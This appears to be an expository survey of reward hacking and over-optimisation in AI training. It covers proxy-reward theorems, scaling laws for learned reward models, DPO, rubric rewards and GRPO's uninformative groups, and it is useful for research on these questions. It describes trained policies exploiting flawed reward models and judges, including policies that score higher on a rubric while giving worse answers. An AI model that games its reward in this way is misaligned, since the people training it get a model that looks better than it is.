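All these results concern the end of the process. Even when Actual Balance holds, an optimiser that stops early may reach a better state than the one it started in. On the route from (3, 3), this happens if it stops anywhere between x = 3 and x = 4.

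Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The ideal loss is the difference in true utility between the best possible state and the state that maximises the proxy, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding and pursuing true utility is better than fully optimising the proxy if doing so uses up less utility than that. The actual loss is the drop in true utility from the starting state to the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

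*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality. A share λ of its motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest from the designer's true goals. Wang and Huang prove that, even without full optimisation, total value falls short of the best possible and no unevaluated aspect gets more effort than it would under the best division.

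Suppose two aspects are equally valuable, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one, at its true value. The best division of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50, for a total value of 14.1. At λ = 0.5 the agent divides its effort 80 to 20, for a total of 13.4, and at λ = 0.9 it chooses 99 to 1, for a total of 10.9. The neglected aspect stays above zero because the agent still gives some weight to the true goals. The theorem doesn't compare the result with any starting point, so it cannot show that optimisation has made things worse.

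Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations leave out more as AI agents gain tools, since every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects it covers tends to zero. But that share is a poor measure of the loss, because many of the uncovered aspects may hardly matter.

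### Changing the proxy or stopping

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to prevent the optimiser from changing the features the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, holding y at 3 limits x to 3.58, which gives a utility of 6.58, close to the best possible.

The other remedy is to change the proxy regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of budget. At (3.58, 3), y is 1.5 times as sensitive as x, so the designer would switch the proxy from x to y. Choosing the most sensitive features guarantees an improvement near the current state, as long as the optimiser cuts unmentioned features only to free budget for gains in the proxy. Otherwise, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the safest response is to switch it off at once. If the designer combines the two remedies by always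 including the most and least sensitive features in the proxy and holding everything else constant, the process reaches the best state. This result assumes compactness, diminishing returns and rising costs.

Neth doubts that designers can meet these requirements. Designers use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters. Yet they would need to know how much each feature contributes to true utility, and to hold constant features they may be unable to measure. Using several proxies doesn't solve this problem, since all of them can omit the same feature.

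Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires less knowledge, because the designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. But even that can be hard to tell, because the harm may appear late or have another cause. On the route from (3, 3), utility peaks at 6.58, but a designer who notices the fall only when x reaches 4 has already lost the whole gain.

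### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the question of whether a proxy can be safe however far it is optimised. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another. If no such pair of policies exists, increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

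Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that also omits the bedroom is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing left in.

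An unhackable proxy can therefore give two policies of different quality the same score, but it cannot score the worse one higher. The robot might never clean the kitchen, in which case the designer would miss an improvement but things would not get worse.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy that omits only the kitchen gives them 1 and 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Randomising lets the robot trade a small chance of cleaning one room for the certainty of cleaning another, much as the optimiser trades continuous features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

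Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the policies under consideration include all small variations on some policy, and the two rewards rank policies differently, then some variation raises one reward and lowers the other, unless one of the rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem still applies if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones.

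For a finite set of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. Skalse and colleagues stated this without exceptions, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof. With two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, so it can't meet all three conditions. The same problem arises whenever the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line, though the correction matters little in practice.

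These theorems concern only whether a misleading pair of policies exists, regardless of how far or how well anyone optimises. A pair counts even if no training process would ever move from one policy to the other, and even if the difference in reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

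A less strict definition ignores small reversals. If a proxy and the true reward never differ by more than ε for any policy, the proxy cannot favour one policy by more than ε while the true reward favours another by more than ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies this reasoning to agents that plan inside a learned simulator, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the simulator assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes at any step, reversals larger than 1 are impossible for plans with an effective length of up to 11 steps. For plans of about 100 steps, the same guarantee requires errors a hundred times smaller.

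### Why limited capability can help

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a fully capable agent with a constrained one. The designer specifies a proxy in advance. The fully capable agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward from all possible policies.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher is the best true reward a policy can get if it reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower is the true reward expected when a fully capable agent optimises a goal unrelated to those wishes. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

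Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold. If V is the threshold, v is the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation, and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, the minimum is

(1/p) · [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))],

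in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe ones to be reasonably sure that the agent can reach one of them.

With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to supply. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are far rarer or particular outcomes are far harder to achieve. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is realistic. For a coding agent, their rough guess is that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas learned reward models rely on such similarities. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar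 outcomes. This can lower the requirement, but Marklund and colleagues expect it to remain large.

The constrained agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. This multiplies each policy's probability by e raised to λ times the policy's proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When λ is small, true reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies, so a proxy with even a slight positive covariance helps at first.

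Suppose half of the starting policies have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and almost all the others have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. One policy in a million has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 5.

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 12.9 | −0.91 |

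At λ = 2 the harmful policy is still rare, but at λ = 4 the agent chooses it about 95% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues' general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, makes the agent do better than the higher baseline. The result requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and at least some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true reward. It doesn't apply to every imperfect proxy, and it doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way for a designer to find the right λ without seeing the true reward.

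## Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Mild optimisation of a proxy can help even where strong optimisation would do harm, but a designer who cannot see the true reward does not know where to stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the point at which further optimisation of a learned reward model starts to do harm. In the experiments, true quality rose and then fell along a simple curve, whose shape depended on the reward model's size and the amount of training data.

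### From early comparisons to later training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pairs of answers that people compare usually come from an early policy, which has learned to imitate answers written by people. To turn the comparisons into a reward model, engineers take a language model, give it an output that produces a single number r, and adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. When people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss that training reduces is

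−ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))].

If A scores one point higher than B, the model gives the observed choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If B scores one point higher, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The engineers then freeze the reward model, and each updated policy writes the next batch of answers for it to score. After many rounds, these answers may look quite unlike the pairs that people compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and training can lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps.

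### A model in place of people

Tracking the true quality of every intermediate policy would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, or gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which answer had the higher gold reward, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human raters. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the others to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

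They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others. The policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters. They used the gold model only to measure the results. On average, gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

The pattern is less regular for single prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from 10 answers picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

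### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gain in gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted was

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how fast the gains erode. The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale because the average maximum of n normally distributed values grows roughly as √(2 ln n), while the KL divergence grows as ln n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

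The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 samples. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 1.08 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

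| KL (nats) | d | n needed | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 8 | out of reach | – | 0.81 |

The location of the peak is much more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. If β were 10% smaller, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 nats to 4.9, while the reinforcement learning peak would move from 20 to 35. An engineer using the formula to decide when to stop optimising would need a very accurate estimate of β.

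The invented coefficients follow the pattern in the experiments, where reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve quality and to reduce it. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting policy's answers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and a change can add to the KL divergence without affecting either reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

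In the regressional Goodhart effect with normal errors, selection partly favours answers that score well by luck, but true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that this effect would lower α, making the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, in which the policy's answers move outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

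### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With the amount of data fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed and β fell as the reward model grew, so a larger model gave about the same early benefit but lost it more slowly.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced the gap between the two scores. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, whereas 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably.

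A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the opposite, that a more capable policy would exploit the proxy's errors sooner, though they tested only these two sizes.

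The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but the gold reward depended only on that distance. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Their experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy trained on M comparisons with a KL budget of K nats cannot gain more than

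σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in the formula reflects the fact that a policy close to its starting point cannot have improved much, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best possible use of the data is to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M.

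If p is 1, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second term from 8.7 to 13.3, but raises the limit on the gain by only 24%, from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that engineers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of ln M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although for the smallest proxy ln M itself fitted about as well. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

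### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

A policy that exploits an error shared by the proxy and the gold model scores higher on both. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real use. All their models had the same GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. The gold model makes errors, such as preferring the pothole to the sponge. Real use also involves a gap between what raters choose and what people want, which the experiment does not measure.

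They also caution against extrapolating the curves to much more capable systems. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and adjust the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which some developers also use to train judges. It starts from a mathematical fact about the KL penalty. If β now stands for the weight of that penalty, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives

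r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers used each method to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

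Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in its square root did about as well, so the results support the curve's general shape more than its exact formula. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

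Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at first. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally probable, so a policy that gives each of them 5% and the unrated answer 90% fits the data as well as one that gives each of them 50%. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as a consistent pattern across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among finished outputs.

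### Errors among the highest scores

Two reward models that make the same number of mistakes can still lead to very different policies, depending on where the mistakes are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *Chasing the Tail*. They defined an answer's true quality, q, as its percentile among the starting policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's average quality is then also its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a random answer from the starting policy. The proxy score is f(q), where f may put answers in the wrong order but leaves the scores evenly spread between 0 and 1.

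Suppose training reaches the exact optimum for a penalty weight β. Theorem 1 gives the distance moved as

KL = [(1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1] / (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln β − ln(e^(1/β) − 1)

and the win rate as

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

Here u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive it. The distance does not depend on f, so a good proxy and a bad one move the policy equally far. The win rate is the average true quality, with weights that rise exponentially with the proxy score. At β = 0.1, the highest-scoring answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest-scoring one.

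Suppose the proxy ranks the top 40% of answers backwards and the rest correctly. Then f⁻¹(u) is u up to 0.6 and 1.6 − u above it. At β = 1, the integral is 0.271 from 0 to 0.6 and 0.705 from 0.6 to 1. Dividing the sum by e − 1 ≈ 1.718 gives a win rate of 0.57. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties and for a proxy that ranks only the worst 40% backwards.

| β | KL (nats) | All correct | Top 40% backwards | Worst 40% backwards |
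|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Towards 0 | No limit | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

Both faulty proxies order 84% of pairs correctly. Under light optimisation they are equally useful and nearly as good as a perfect proxy. As optimisation increases, errors at the bottom of the ranking stop mattering, while errors at the top make the win rate peak at about 0.70 and then fall. It never drops below its starting level of 0.5, because even the answer the proxy ranks highest is better than 60% of the others.

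Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation arises mainly from errors about high-quality answers, but their formula gives the most weight to answers with high proxy scores, which may not be good. The proxy in the last column confuses bad answers only with other bad answers. A proxy that instead gave the worst 1% of answers the highest scores and ranked everything else correctly would still order 98% of pairs correctly. However, the win rate would be 0.81 at β = 0.1 and 0.37 at β = 0.01, where the policy has moved 3.6 nats, as far as best-of-100. With no penalty, the win rate would fall almost to zero.

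The theorem also assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores. Real errors are partly random and may have heavy tails.

Best-of-n also gives the most weight to high scores. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. An error confined to that 1% has little effect until n is around 100, so a test with 32 answers per prompt could easily miss it. However, when Gui and colleagues tested real reward models, they rarely found failures among the top scores.

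The researchers did deliberately cause one such failure, by having a Tulu reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems without seeing the problems. The share of correct answers chosen peaked when the model chose from four answers (n = 4) and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. There was no clear decline when the model saw the problems, or when the researchers replaced each problem with a placeholder, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing information.

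*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) supports the concern about high scores with a larger sample: 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so incorrect answers can get many of the highest scores. In some settings, accuracy fell as n, the number of answers to choose from, grew.

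### Rubrics refined on great answers

A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to rank them well, and the early policy rarely writes any. Stronger models can supply them, but an ordinary reward model may then learn the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues saw this with medical questions. When they trained the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own answers, the resulting policy won 26.8% of its contests against a stronger model. The win rate fell to 22.4% when they used comparisons of answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

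Instead, they used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked each answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked it to add or change criteria to distinguish them. They repeated this with the two highest-scoring answers in a pool, which focused the refinement on the best answers.

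One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric had criteria for saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for a detail about the nerves affected. Only one answer met them, and it scored 25 out of 27 while the other scored 22.

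After refinement with four pairs of great answers, the rubrics' accuracy rose from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of strong answers and from 66.2% to 68.9% on pairs of weak answers. Ties counted as wrong, so a score below 50% is not necessarily worse than chance. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong preferences.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with little training in following instructions, on each set of rubrics. The table shows its win rates against Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The varied set used answers from 16 leading models.

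| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitating great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

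In longer training runs on health and finance, refinement with better and more varied answers also reduced over-optimisation.

Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the fairest test of the theory, because both involve the same amount of refinement. The great pair did better in all three domains, by 3.1 to 4.1 points. The larger gains from four pairs could also come from the rubrics being longer and more detailed, regardless of which answers they help to separate.

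GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests, a deliberate choice that removes any disagreement between the source of the reward and the final judge, much as in Gao's experiment. But the win rates therefore measure quality as judged by GPT-4.1. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test marked against criteria written by doctors, give some independent support. They rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. With one good pair, however, the win rate rose slightly while the HealthBench score fell to 0.291.

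### Rubric rewards under other judges

Rubric rewards can fail in much the same way as learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness could not make the scores move in opposite directions, though the stronger judge's errors might also change as the model does.

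Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated bad marking from bad rubrics by comparing each marker's verdicts with those of three leading models from different developers. When GPT-4o-mini marked medical answers, it credited the policy with newly satisfying some criteria, and the share of these criteria that all three models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as marker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or merely implied the required point.

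The rubrics remained flawed even with the stronger marker. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time, but judges who compared answers without one preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular points, so this resembles the earlier problem of a proxy that leaves out part of what matters.

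*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in medical consultations. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and a judge from another developer preferred it in nearly all pairs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the win rates in *Chasing the Tail*, where GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers without a rubric and found large improvements. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues began with a model that won only 5 to 11% of its contests, so there were many obvious faults for a rubric to correct, while Mahmoud and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well. The judge may also matter, since GPT-4.1 was judging policies trained on its own criteria. Nobody has yet tested rubrics refined on great answers with both a strong starting model and an independent judge.

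### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Developers usually choose a reward model or judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on test comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested several measures of ranking accuracy, including versions that give more weight to harmful errors. None correlated above 0.4 with the true improvement from training, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast a policy learns.

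Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a verdict. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for short stories, labelled the comparisons used to train the smaller judges. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. But when the judges were used to train story-writing policies, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. One reasoning judge was also more useful for training policies partway through its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at the end, when it was 82.3%.

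Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao's result on reward-model size. With a reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier. A policy of 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one of 4 billion at about step 320, while smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Gao's two policies, by contrast, peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is not a direct contradiction, because a larger policy may move further in each step and so reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

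The gold judge in this experiment was a verdict-only model from the same family, and may have been biased towards policies trained with similar judges. A different judge preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of verdict-only training began with the same line.

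## When every output gets the same score

A reward can stop providing a training signal even when it scores every output correctly. A model's output probabilities must add up to one, so a training step can make some outputs more likely only by making others less likely. Training therefore depends on how the scores differ, not on how high they are. If every output scores the same, whether 0.9 or 0.1, the scores give no basis for favouring any of them. As a model improves, more of its outputs may get the same score.

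### Groups with equal rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models on mathematics and code, makes this explicit. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is then

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

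When the policy passes a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is uninformative with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Uninformative groups of 8 | Groups of 8 drawn per informative one | Uninformative groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | 1.2 | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 1.8 | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 3.0 | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 12.9 | 72% |

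The figures for pass rates of 5% and 1% are the same as for 95% and 99%, so a policy also learns little from prompts that are far too hard. Average accuracy can hide the problem. A policy that passes half its prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time has an average accuracy of 50%, but it learns nothing from 92% of its groups of eight. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, sampled 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B-Base before training it. In 92 of the 256 groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong.

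The marking in these examples is perfect, but a pass/fail key ignores any differences in clarity or soundness of reasoning between right answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* measured how much a model still learns once its training reward has stopped rising. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on eight problems, with correct answers as the key, and came within 1% of its maximum reward at step 302. By then its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 other problems, had risen by 29.7 points, and further training added at most 1.5 points.

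Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem when the scores are fine-grained. Eight answers scored between 0.90 and 0.91 get advantages as large as eight answers spread in the same way between 0 and 1. If the small differences are noise, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

### Skipping uninformative groups

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system of the same name, reports that all-correct groups became steadily more common during training. This leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch and makes its update smaller and noisier. DAPO therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. With this change, the system reached the same performance faster.

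Discarding groups with identical scores means more sampling. At a 99% pass rate, the policy has to write about 100 answers to produce one group of eight with mixed scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that the share of discarded prompts rises as the policy improves but levels off below 100%, because the policy still gets mixed results on some prompts.

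Dynamic sampling doesn't always help, either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy with groups of eight peaked around step 75, after which dynamic sampling hindered further improvement. The paper's explanation is that filtering may remove all of a prompt's correct answers, but that doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or discards whole groups, so the cause remains unclear.

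*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that the filter makes training inefficient on problems the policy usually fails, because it raises the average penalty on wrong answers more than it raises the average bonus for right ones. The averages shift because the filter drops the all-wrong groups, whose answers carried no penalty. But the advantages within each remaining group don't change and still add up to zero.

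More seriously, the filter recovers nothing from the prompts it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for confining training to problems of middling difficulty, and proposes drawing more answers to the harder ones instead. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight answers include a correct one about 8% of the time, and 300 answers include one 95% of the time. Once the policy always passes, however, extra sampling does not help, and only harder problems or a finer measure of quality can restore the signal.

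### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but the differences may be too small to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this using reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the outputs that the current policy writes for a prompt. Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks outputs correctly, so it ignores how far apart their scores are. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 is as accurate as one that gives them 1 and 0, but its reward variance is a million times smaller.

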